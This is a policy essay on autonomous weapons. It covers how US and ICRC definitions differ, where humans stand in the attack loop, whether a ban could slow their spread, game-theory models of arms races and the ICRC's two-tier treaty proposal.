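# Whether autonomous weapons will spread despite a ban, and whether human control can keep pace with them

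## What autonomous weapons are and where people stand in the loop

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Automatic guns that defend warships against incoming missiles have worked this way for decades, and land mines also fit a broad reading of the definition. Armies are now extending this autonomy to weapons that search for their targets, such as loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area, then dive on a target and explode. Campaigners call autonomous weapons "killer robots", and states have argued for more than a decade over whether to ban or limit them.

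Two claims recur in the debate over autonomous weapons: that these weapons will spread even if a treaty bans them, and that a person who must approve each attack is too slow for fighting at machine speed. Testing either claim requires defining what counts as an autonomous weapon and specifying what a person does during an attack.

### Two definitions

Most people borrow their definition of an autonomous weapon from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The department issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. Under the 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force on it. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* compares the two versions and shows that the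 2012 text had "a human operator" instead. Dropping "human" did not change the definition, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, also reads the new text as keeping the old definition.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered another update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). In a letter that month, US Senator Gallego (2026), who was worried about a hurried rewrite, called the January 2023 text the Pentagon's core policy document on such weapons.

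How the Pentagon classifies a weapon depends largely on the word "select", which the directive uses to mean identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets. Under its glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who sends a weapon against a particular column of tanks on a particular road has therefore selected the target, and the Pentagon calls the weapon semi-autonomous. If the operator sends it against any tank of a given model, the weapon selects the target.

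The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the law of war, defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same terms as the United States. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) covers weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. After activation, sensor readings (heat, movement, shape, weight, radio signals) trigger the attack when they fit a "target profile", a general description such as the radar signature, speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", as the ICRC's standing position puts it, nor the precise time or place of the attack. A newer ICRC summary (2026) is even closer to the American wording, describing weapons that "once activated, can select and engage" targets.

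The two bodies still disagree about which weapons to include. After a soldier arms an anti-vehicle mine and walks away, a sensor sets it off under the weight of a passing truck, without anyone choosing that truck as the target. The ICRC lists mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Mines seem to meet the American definition too, but the directive's opening section explicitly excludes them from its scope.

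The sensor-fused munition is harder to classify and more useful for thinking about drones. Its warheads scan the ground beneath them and fire at whatever looks like a vehicle. It is autonomous by the ICRC's definition because the sensor match determines which vehicle gets hit. Under the directive, it appears to count as semi-autonomous when a gunner fires it at a particular tank formation, because the gunner has already selected a specific target group. It would not count as semi-autonomous if the gunner fired it at an area where tanks might turn up. The American category therefore depends partly on how troops use a weapon, and an inspector could not determine it from the hardware alone.

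### The steps of an attack

Suppose an army sends a drone to attack a supply truck. A person or a machine has to find the truck, identify it as military and not a farmer's, decide to attack it, strike it, and assess the result. People call these steps the "loop" and describe human control by where a person stands in relation to it. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is activated.

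| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | A person or software searches the road | Software searches while a supervisor watches | Software searches and nobody watches |
| Identify | Software may mark the truck; a person checks it | Software matches the truck to a profile; the supervisor checks if there is time | Software matches the truck to a profile |
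| Decide | A person approves the attack on this truck | The attack goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it | The match triggers the attack |
| Strike | A pilot or onboard software steers | Software steers; the supervisor can abort up to a point | Software steers and nobody can abort |
| Assess | A person reviews the result | The supervisor reviews it and can halt further attacks | People learn the result later from other sources, if at all |

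The term "human in the loop" is looser than it sounds, because it requires a person only to make the decision to attack. The Pentagon allows software in a semi-autonomous weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones selected, time the shot and steer the last part of the flight, as long as an operator keeps control over which targets to attack. A crew could automate nearly everything else, so that the operator only pressed a button when a box appeared around a target, and there would still be a human in the loop. That button press may not amount to a check, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

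Moving a person from in the loop to on the loop changes what happens if they do nothing, because the drone then attacks the truck instead of sparing it. The supervisor can stop the attack only during the intervention window, the time between when they can see what the weapon is about to do and when it can no longer be stopped. If the drone marks the truck from 400 metres away and dives at 40 metres a second, the window is at most ten seconds, and the video delay and the supervisor's reaction time use up part of that. The Pentagon requires that operators be able to end a supervised weapon's engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it doesn't specify how many seconds they must have.

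The phrase "out of the loop" can wrongly suggest that no person decided anything. When a drone selects and strikes a truck on its own, someone has still chosen the road, the hours and the target profile, and launched the drone. For this reason, the ICRC objects to saying that weapons make decisions. It holds that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and that human commanders must judge whether the attack is lawful. But the person who launched the drone approved a rule for striking vehicles of a certain shape on that road that afternoon, and the drone applied it without that person seeing or assessing the particular truck.

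### Known weapons on this scale

The remotely piloted drone is the simplest case because people carry out all five steps. A pilot flies it to the truck by video, and a person gives the order to attack. This takes many people. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts three to six for a single small drone in Ukraine, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer for the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

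A drone with terminal guidance carries software that steers the last part of its flight to a target a person has already chosen. The pilot marks a truck, for example, and the software keeps tracking it even if jamming then cuts the video. This is not an autonomous weapon under either definition. The ICRC excludes weapons whose only autonomy lies in functions such as navigation or locking on to pre-defined targets, and the Pentagon lists terminal guidance as a semi-autonomous function. Once the link is lost, the pilot cannot call the drone off, but still counts as in the loop because the scale is based on who selects the target, not on whether anyone can stop the strike in its last seconds.

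The ship-defence gun in automatic mode is autonomous on both definitions, with a human on the loop. It fires at incoming missiles that fit its profile while a sailor stands by to cancel. The Pentagon exempts supervised weapons like this from its senior review if they attack objects and defend crewed ships, bases or similar sites against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Mines are an obvious exception, but most autonomous weapons in use today are more like this gun than like the drone on the road. According to the ICRC, armies generally use them only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost all of them have a supervisor who can intervene in real time.

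The radar-hunting loitering munition circles over an area and dives on a radar whose signal matches its profile. Nobody picks the particular radar, so the munition is also autonomous. The human is on the loop if the crew keeps a working link and an abort command, and out of the loop otherwise. The munition's targets are easier to tell from civilian objects than those of the drone in the example, because few civilian objects emit a signal like a military radar's, whereas an army truck can look much like any other truck.

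A drone with no radio link is an autonomous weapon only if it selects its own target. This is the easiest case to misjudge, because people tend to assume that any drone nobody is flying must be autonomous. A drone that flies to fixed map coordinates and explodes there selects nothing. If a pilot chose a truck as the target before the link was lost, the drone is using terminal guidance over a longer part of its flight. If the drone instead reaches a road and attacks the first vehicle that fits a profile, it is an autonomous weapon, and the human is out of the loop because supervision also needs a link. The military pressure for autonomy comes from the risk of losing that link. According to CSIS, most of today's drones become scrap when jamming, terrain or distance cuts the connection.

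### Software that proposes targets

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans to people but does not itself fire. The ICRC excludes such software from its definition of autonomous weapons. The US directive applies only to weapon systems, so it appears to exclude the software too. A program that marks trucks for an operator is therefore covered by the directive when it runs inside a drone, but apparently not when it runs on a computer at headquarters.

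Bondar and Mande want to close that gap. They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, whether in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further intervention. This seems right. If a headquarters program assigned trucks to drones and launched them with no one approving, it would hardly matter whether the computer was in the drone or at headquarters. But they add that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, including software that only ranks targets for an officer to approve. An officer who approves targets badly is still making the decision, and a definition that ignored this could not distinguish weak human control from none.

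Loose use of the term "autonomous weapons" makes all of this harder. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what it means. Bondar and Mande write in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

### What the US directive requires of people

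American policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and reporters often describe it that way. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise that judgement earlier, when planning the mission and setting its area and duration. A weapon that cannot finish within those limits must break off or get further input from the operator.

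The directive requires senior officials to review new autonomous weapons but does not ban any type. Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The exemptions include the supervised defensive weapons described above, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Advocates and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense, a trade publication, about the 2023 reissue saw no major new limits in it. The directive does not bind the CIA, as Human Rights Watch points out.

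The confusion also appears in the Pentagon's own statements. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, an official promises that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The same report says revised targeting doctrine describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which puts the human on the loop. The official may have been describing current practice with AI, but the directive does not require a human in the loop for every critical operational decision.

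The law of war applies to all weapons, including autonomous ones, so attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. No treaty deals with autonomous weapons as a class. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reported that the Geneva conference of November 2026 agreed only to keep working on an instrument for another two years.

### Three claims about spread and one about speed

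The claim that autonomous weapons "will be built anyway" can mean at least three things. The first is that someone, somewhere, will build them. If mines and ship-defence guns count, that came true long ago, and if only drones that search for trucks or people count, one determined state or armed group is enough to make it true. The second is that the leading armies will field them as ordinary equipment, which depends on whether commanders trust them and what rivals do. The third is that a treaty would make no difference. This is by far the strongest claim, because it requires showing that there would be as many of these weapons, aimed at the same targets under the same conditions, with a treaty as without one. Even if some states ignored a treaty, it could still make a difference by keeping the weapons away from crowds or out of most arsenals. Evidence for the first claim is plentiful, but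 it provides little support for the third.

The claim about speed is independent of all three. It concerns the decision step of an attack, and whether a person can complete it before the chance to strike or defend has passed. The answer may well differ from weapon to weapon. A sailor may have no time to approve each shot at a missile seconds from hitting the ship, while a drone crew watching a truck on an open road may have minutes.

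## The view that they will be built whatever treaties say

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, have set out this view most fully. In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), they predicted that lethal autonomous machines "will inevitably enter the future battlefield". They expected better sensors and computers to make the machines possible, and armies to want them because fighting was getting faster and politicians were under pressure to protect soldiers and civilians. A year later, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, they concluded that a global ban would not stop use "by the states whose acquisition of such weaponry would be most dangerous".

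Their forecast is more modest than the word "inevitable" suggests. They expected genuine autonomy to stay rare for the foreseeable future and to appear mainly where people react too slowly. They also denied that they were making "a veiled threat in the guise of a prediction", because they thought states could and should regulate the weapons as they emerged. Anderson (2017) still called autonomous weapons "merely hypothetical" and asked why anyone would hurry to write a treaty on them when states showed little interest in one on cyber-weapons, which were already in use. Weapons that are still hypothetical may be inevitable, but the forecast then has no date, and a treaty that delayed them by twenty years would have achieved something.

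After Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012, Evan Ackerman, robotics editor of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, wrote in *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*, "You can't simply outlaw progress because you think something bad might happen." In July 2015, thousands of researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Definitions of that phrase vary, but it broadly means that people understand, limit and answer for what a weapon does. The letter, in the copy published by Stop Killer Robots (2015), put deployment "within years, not decades". Ackerman (2015) replied in *We should not ban 'Killer Robots,' and here's why* that "we're not going to be able to prevent them from existing", so the real task was to make them ethical. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*,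 also a response to the letter, instead predicted that support for a ban would grow as the machines became more feasible.

### Small steps and civilian parts

Anderson and Waxman's main objection to a treaty is that states will never agree on how autonomous a weapon must be before it is banned. They imagine a small armed robot that peacekeepers use to scout a city with snipers. The first version spots enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. In the next version, the robot starts the attack itself and the operator can only veto it. A later version fires on its own and asks permission only when it expects civilian harm above a set level. If the enemy then jams the radio link, the designers may remove the link and let the robot follow its own programming.

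By the end, the human is no longer in the loop, although each change looked like a modest improvement to a robot the army already owned. Anderson and Waxman add that whether a weapon is autonomous in practice may depend less on its design than on whether operators can really do their assigned job.

If this is right, a treaty that banned weapons by their degree of autonomy would produce endless disputes about borderline cases. But those disputes wouldn't prove that states can't ban the clear cases, or that anyone will build them. The Pentagon's directive already draws a line through the same continuum to decide which weapons need senior review. The Pentagon has an easier task, because it can examine its own weapons and settle doubtful cases by itself, whereas a treaty would need rival governments to agree. Anderson and Waxman call such agreement "unattainable", but it seems more accurate to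 call it difficult.

Part of the difficulty is that people worry about different things. In the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* (2018), Kathleen McKendrick, a British Army major, gave examples: a machine gun triggered by a heat sensor, a system that floods its operators with information, and a drone crew that feels detached from its decisions. All of these count as losing control, but one rule would hardly fix them all. A total ban on autonomous weapons depends most heavily on a single definition, and some of its earlier aims have narrowed. In August 2026, the United Nations and the Red Cross jointly asked for bans and restrictions but not a blanket ban, according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). Such rules could depend on what a weapon attacks or where, which may be easier to define than how autonomous it is.

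Ackerman's 2015 essay relies more on the civilian origins of the technology. In a passage that appears in Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots*, he argues that there is "simply too much commercial value" in quadcopters with longer endurance, more autonomy and bigger payloads for anyone to stop the research. Armies want the same improvements. Patrick Lin, an ethicist who sympathised with a ban, said in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* that it was "a short hop from innocent research to weaponization". Anderson and Waxman apply the point to software, arguing that a program that decides when a care robot should take emergency action is not so different from one that decides when to fire.

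Governments are not going to ban cameras, chips and tracking software, and this is good evidence that someone will build autonomous weapons. It is weaker evidence that leading armies will field them, because an army also has to test a weapon, train people to use it and trust it near its own troops.

Civilian parts don't make a treaty unworkable either. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary industrial uses, yet Anderson and Waxman concede in a footnote that the chemical and biological weapons treaties have been effective. They attribute this largely to a shared understanding of what the finished weapon was, so that the treaties had only to regulate the lawful materials that lead to it. With autonomous weapons, they say, states would first have to decide which finished weapons to forbid. The argument from civilian parts therefore depends on the argument from small steps. If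 states could agree on what to ban, the civilian parts would make the ban harder to enforce, but in principle no more so than with chemicals.

### Fear of a rival

A state might prefer a world without autonomous weapons and still build them because it expects a rival to do so. Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela, who taught at the US Military Academy, made this case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the "Stop the Killer Robot" Debate* while the Pentagon was preparing its 2023 directive. They warned that states accepting a ban would lose access to technology that "could be decisive in a future conflict". Human Rights Watch had cited the same fear as a reason for a ban, arguing that once one state acquired the weapons, others might feel they had to follow.

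A simple game shows how much follows from this fear. Two states, A and B, each choose to abstain or build. The numbers show how much each state values an outcome, with A's first.

| First game | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B abstains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by abstaining. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by abstaining. Building is one point better either way, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both build and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by abstaining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone doesn't change the outcome, because even a state that fully trusts its treaty partner does better by cheating.

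Suppose that being the only side to build the weapons is worth less than mutual restraint, perhaps because building them is expensive, provokes the rival or makes an accidental war more likely.

| Second game | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's best choice now depends on what it expects from B. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will abstain. On average, abstaining is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to A, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so abstaining is better when *p* is above one half. If A thinks B is 60% likely to abstain, abstaining is worth 2.8 and building 2.6. At 40%, abstaining is worth 2.2 and building 2.4, so A builds. This game is called a stag hunt. Two states can end up building purely out of mistrust, and a treaty can help even without penalties if it makes each side confident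 enough that the other will abstain.

Much of the dispute about inevitability is about which of the two games states are playing. Anderson and Waxman's account is closer to the first, because they expect a less scrupulous state to gain a significant advantage from weapons that the United States would consider unlawful. States' behavior so far doesn't settle the question. The World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017) reported that few countries had renounced autonomous weapons and that most major military powers had not ruled them out. According to Scientific American's *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon reportedly planned to field autonomous military vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China. A state in the first game would behave like this, but so would a state in the second that thought its rival had a 40% chance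 of abstaining.

Both tables may be wrong. In each, the states do better if both abstain than if both build. But Anderson and Waxman think autonomous weapons might eventually spare more civilians than the alternatives. If so, the best outcome could be for both states to build lawful versions, and there would be no dilemma for a ban to solve.

Secrecy makes the first game harder to escape. Anderson and Waxman say every arms treaty has to cope with defection, especially when the technology also has civilian uses, and they describe weapon systems "distinguishable only in terms of digital ones and zeroes". A software update might turn a drone that waits for approval into one that doesn't. If so, inspecting the hardware won't reveal a violation, though this doesn't show that states would want to cheat.

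In the first game, the average penalty for cheating on a treaty has to be larger than the one point a state gains by cheating. If the penalty is 4 points and the chance of detection is one in four, a cheating state loses 1 point on average, which only cancels the gain. In the second game, a state that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat, but that trust is harder to establish if neither state can see what the other is doing.

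Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, doubted that the fear of falling behind would push careful states into fielding unlawful weapons. Blanchard (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons*, argued that a weapon unable to meet the law of war would probably give its owner no military advantage. To help win a war, a weapon has to hit the most important targets in the right order, which takes more judgement than telling military targets from civilian ones. Software that can't tell them apart is unlikely to prioritise targets well, and an enemy could fool it with decoys like those Serbia used during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. In terms of the game, Blanchard is saying that building such a weapon alone isn't worth 4. He also pointed out that no major power was rushing to field autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon had no formal programme to acquire one.

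That last piece of evidence concerns 2014 and has little bearing on today. The reasoning is better, but it applies only when the weapon's mistakes hurt the side using it. An army that doesn't care about civilians loses only a drone when one hits a farmer's truck, and if drones are cheap, it may accept many such losses. On a front line that civilians have fled, software that attacks any truck could be right most of the time.

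Anderson and Waxman expected somebody to sell an urban weapon that attacks whoever is shooting, with no regard for bystanders. They did not expect the United States to copy it, but they thought American forces would need faster and more autonomous defences against it. One reckless builder could therefore still lead careful armies to adopt more autonomous systems, a possibility Blanchard's argument doesn't rule out.

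### Groups that sign nothing and states that keep their word

Armed groups don't sign the treaties that bind states. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, gave ISIS as an example of a group that might acquire autonomous weapons even under a UN ban. An essay in The Cipher Brief, a security publication, concluded that terrorists and rogue regimes would use automation for malicious purposes whatever law-abiding nations decided.

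This is probably true, and it means someone will build autonomous weapons, but we can infer almost nothing from it about leading armies. A group that modifies a few dozen commercial drones is dangerous, but in a different way from a state that orders a hundred thousand. Mark Gubrud, a peace and defence scholar who signed the 2015 letter, dismissed the threat from small actors when he spoke to Communications of the ACM and worried instead about an arms race leading to a new Cold War.

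A more serious argument is that a ban would bind only scrupulous states, which implies that it would do harm. Nasu and Korpela expected many of the states investing heavily in the technology to stay out of any treaty, so it would bind only those that joined. Robert (2021), in *Is the use of autonomous weapons inevitable?*, wrote that about 30 states favoured a complete ban but carried little weight internationally, while the main producers and users included the United States, China and Russia.

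The argument succeeds only if reckless states stay out of the treaty or cheat, and law-abiding states give up something useful that they could have used lawfully. If Blanchard is right about crude weapons, a law-abiding state loses little by renouncing them. It could lose a lot by renouncing an automatic missile defence, and The Cipher Brief's concern was with such defensive uses. However, the 2015 letter called for a ban only on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. "Offensive" is hard to define, since the same drone can defend a town or attack one, but a treaty could exempt missile defences by name. The strength of the objection therefore depends on what the treaty would prohibit.

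### From spread to futility

If thirty states would field truck-hunting drones without a treaty and ten would field them with one, the drones will be built either way, but the treaty will keep them out of twenty arsenals. It might also hamper the other ten. The Conversation (2015) argued that violators of a ban would have to develop the technology themselves because they could not simply buy the weapons. Supporters of a ban can therefore accept that the weapons are spreading. Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which supports a ban, says that they already exist and that armies are using them in some current conflicts.

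Vice, in a piece largely sympathetic to Ackerman, remarked that "the futility of a ban isn't really an argument against a ban". Even if a ban would achieve nothing, anyone arguing that states should oppose it also has to show that it would have drawbacks.

Anderson and Waxman answer both points. They judge a ban by whether it stops the most dangerous users, and they think it would not. If the ten remaining states included every government likely to start a war or fire into crowded cities, the other twenty would have gained little safety by abstaining. They might even have made things worse by giving up weapons that could have hit fewer civilians. A ban on research would also keep anyone from finding out whether such weapons were possible.

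This position is coherent, but it now rests mostly on claims other than inevitability. These concern who would stay outside a treaty, how those states would behave once most others had renounced the weapons, and whether the promised precision would arrive. On precision, Anderson and Waxman claim only that autonomous weapons "could in the long run be more discriminating". So they are weighing a possible humanitarian gain against a possible restraint on weapons, and we can't tell which is larger from the fact that somebody will build the weapons anyway.

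### What they would do instead

Few of these writers want to leave autonomous weapons unregulated. Anderson and Waxman would start from the existing law of war and from Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway, and Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s. For autonomous weapons, Anderson and Waxman want reviews to begin during research, before engineers settle the design and the government has spent too much to turn back. They expect responsible states to give early weapons simple, strict rules, such as not firing if anyone is within a set distance of the target.

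They would then build shared norms on this practice. The United States would publish its principles, explain how it reviews weapons and share test results with allies, and its standards might eventually shape export controls. Legal experts could write guidance, as a NATO-sponsored group was doing for cyber warfare. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, also wants the United States to lead work on a law-of-war manual instead of a ban. Nasu and Korpela see even less need for new rules, because the law already prohibits autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably.

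The states Anderson and Waxman worry about most are the least likely to follow norms. They say norms would "raise the political and diplomatic costs to adversaries" of using unlawful weapons. If so, a treaty should be able to do the same. But if hostile governments don't care about those costs, norms will bind only scrupulous states, which is also the complaint about a ban. Anderson and Waxman admit that defence officials will want to disclose little, so other states would mostly have to take those officials' weapons reviews on trust.

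Norms have two advantages over a ban. States can revise them as the technology changes, whereas a treaty might fix a definition too early. Norms also let law-abiding armies keep the weapons that pass review. These are good reasons to prefer norms if autonomous weapons turn out to be as precise as Anderson and Waxman hope, but they don't show that norms would restrain a reckless state better than a treaty.

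## The view that a treaty can still hold them back

Supporters of a treaty accept much of the argument that autonomous weapons will inevitably spread. The researchers who signed the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) expected the weapons to be cheap, to need no rare materials and eventually to reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. But they thought this depended on a choice that a few governments had yet to make. The letter describes an arms race as "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushes ahead. The major powers would then mass-produce the weapons, which would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach the black market. On this view, a treaty could prevent that spread by stopping the arms race before it starts.

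In Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots*, one of the letter's drafters argued that armies afraid of losing their technical edge would pay to improve autonomous weapons, and that older models would then become easier for everyone else to get. Anyone could already fit a quadcopter with sensors, software and a gun, the drafter wrote, but it would be crude and would do little against advanced defences. Early self-driving vehicles were just as poor until decades of government funding, and then private money, improved them.

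This is a fair answer to the objection that someone will build the weapons anyway, because what an armed group can build depends partly on what armies have already paid to develop. But it was stronger in 2015 than it is now. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) cites growing reports that armies are testing and deploying autonomous weapons, so a new treaty would have to slow a race that has already begun. Toby Walsh, who helped publish the letter, didn't think the existence of the weapons weakened the case. In a reply to the philosopher Jai Galliott in The Conversation, he pointed out that anti-personnel mines also existed before states banned them.

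*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) argues that states should prohibit only a military practice, to avoid restricting civilian technology. Its model is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which protects soldiers' eyes but lets armies use lasers for other purposes.

Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, are most worried about two autonomous forces meeting in a crisis. Each side's software would react to the other's in a fraction of a second, and nobody could test the combination beforehand. In 2011, the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until a biology textbook cost $23.7 million, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in. If programs reacting to each other this way controlled armed swarms, a glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket could start the shooting before anyone could step in. In *Stepping back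 from the brink* (2021), Sauer still considered regulation imperative because he judged the strategic and ethical risks to outweigh the military benefits.

Mark Gubrud traces his support for a ban to 1988, when a US Navy crew relying on a complex automated system shot down an Iranian airliner. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, he argues that a ban on machines deciding to kill is simple enough for most people to accept. If states can't agree on that, he doubts they could negotiate detailed rules for how armed machines should behave near one another.

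In KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), Georgia Hinds, the ICRC's legal adviser, calls letting an algorithm determine who dies a "moral red line" and says better technology can't fix the problem. If she is right, the more precise weapons that Anderson and Waxman hope for would not resolve her objection. Her argument will not persuade people who judge weapons only by how many civilians they kill.

### Restraint without universal obedience

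Galliott called UN bans virtually useless. Walsh replied that stigma had limited the use of chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, even though some states had broken those bans or never joined them. He gave little evidence of how much of that restraint came from stigma, and a treaty could also influence states that had not joined in other ways.

A treaty's most tangible effect would be on factories. If it banned production and export as well as use, firms in member states could not openly make the weapons in bulk, and member states could not buy them from anyone. Manufacturers elsewhere could continue, but would have fewer customers. To restrict supply severely, the treaty would need the big producers to join, but InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report on the Geneva conference, lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of binding rules.

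Even if those producers joined, a treaty would mainly restrict the better weapons. Altmann and Sauer thought in 2017 that a minor state, and perhaps an armed group, could already adapt a remotely controlled drone to fire on its own at anything that matched a simple pattern. Software is also easy to copy or steal. Much would also depend on the treaty's wording. Their proposal bans only deployment and use, though it notes valid arguments for also banning development and testing. A treaty that narrow might leave exports legal.

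Even governments outside the treaty, including great powers, may avoid a weapon that most of the world finds disgraceful, because they want allies and trade. But this stigma depends on people finding out what the weapon did. The injuries from mines or blinding lasers would help identify the weapon, whereas a drone that picks its own victim leaves the same wreckage as one with a pilot. A state that used such a drone could deny that the drone had chosen its own target. Altmann and Sauer would make treaty members keep secure records of the data passing between weapons and operators, but states outside the treaty would have no duty to keep any.

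The 2015 letter also appealed to scientists' reputations. Its signatories wrote that most AI researchers, like most chemists and biologists, didn't want to build weapons or see others tarnish their field by doing so. By mid-January 2016, Stop Killer Robots counted 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people among the signatories. Some companies agreed, according to Altmann and Sauer. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian firm, joined the campaign, and 116 leaders of AI and robotics companies urged the UN in a letter to do more.

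Signing a letter requires little sacrifice, though, especially from a firm with no weapons contract to lose. A treaty would make it a legal duty in member states not to build autonomous weapons, and would give employees elsewhere a standard to cite when they refused such work. It could do this even if the great powers did not join, but it would not stop their arms makers from hiring willing engineers.

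Allies probably have more influence than scientists over a great power that fights in coalitions. If most of its partners joined the treaty, the United States would have to plan joint operations with countries that could not fire these weapons and might not allow them to fly from their bases. The effect would depend on what the treaty said about helping non-members. According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Belgium, a NATO member, and New Zealand were among seven countries that proposed negotiations before the November 2026 conference. The United States could feel this pressure without joining, but several of its main military partners would have to join. Russia and China rely less on such partners, so they would feel less pressure.

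A treaty could also make the weapons riskier to use, because violations would be easier to prove. Under the existing law of war, an accuser has to show, for example, that an attack failed to distinguish civilians from combatants. If a treaty prohibited autonomous weapons that target people, using one would be a violation even if it hit only soldiers. Members could prosecute their own commanders. They would have only political tools, such as sanctions, against states outside the treaty, and these work less well on a great power or a state that a great power protects.

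None of this would prevent the accidental war that Altmann, Sauer and Gubrud fear, because that danger arises between rivals with fast autonomous forces, and both would have to accept limits. In 2016 the United States gave some sign that it might hold back if others did. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, said it would not let machines make lethal decisions except where events moved faster than human reactions, but that it might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing. A government in a stag hunt, where restraint is the better choice only if the rival also abstains, would say this, but so would a government that had already decided to build the weapons and wanted someone else to blame.

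### Two tiers

The 2015 letter opposed only "offensive" weapons, which left room for missile defences, and Walsh said its signatories had nothing against the Phalanx, a ship-defence gun. But Altmann and Sauer point out that some automatic defences also target the source of incoming fire, which makes it hard to call them purely defensive.

The ICRC instead classifies weapons by how predictable they are and what they attack. Its May 2021 position asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to apply force against people.

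States would allow all other autonomous weapons under a combination of limits. They could restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles or tanks, and limit how long a weapon operates, over what area and on what scale, so that a person can still judge each attack. They could also keep the weapons away from civilians and require a supervisor who can intervene and switch them off in time.

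Diplomats call this the two-tier approach because it would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC says most members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which states discuss the issue in Geneva, have expressed readiness for such commitments. The ICRC's proposal would probably apply to some familiar examples as follows.

| Weapon | Likely status under the ICRC's proposal |
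|---|---|
| Ship-defence gun that fires at incoming missiles | Legal, with a supervisor who can stop it |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Legal within a set area and time, if the crew can call it off |
| Drone that hunts army trucks without a radio link | Doubtful, because nobody can intervene |
| Sentry gun that fires at people by itself | Illegal, because it targets people |
| Weapon that changes its own targeting rules in use, in ways its operators cannot foresee | Illegal, because its effects are unpredictable |

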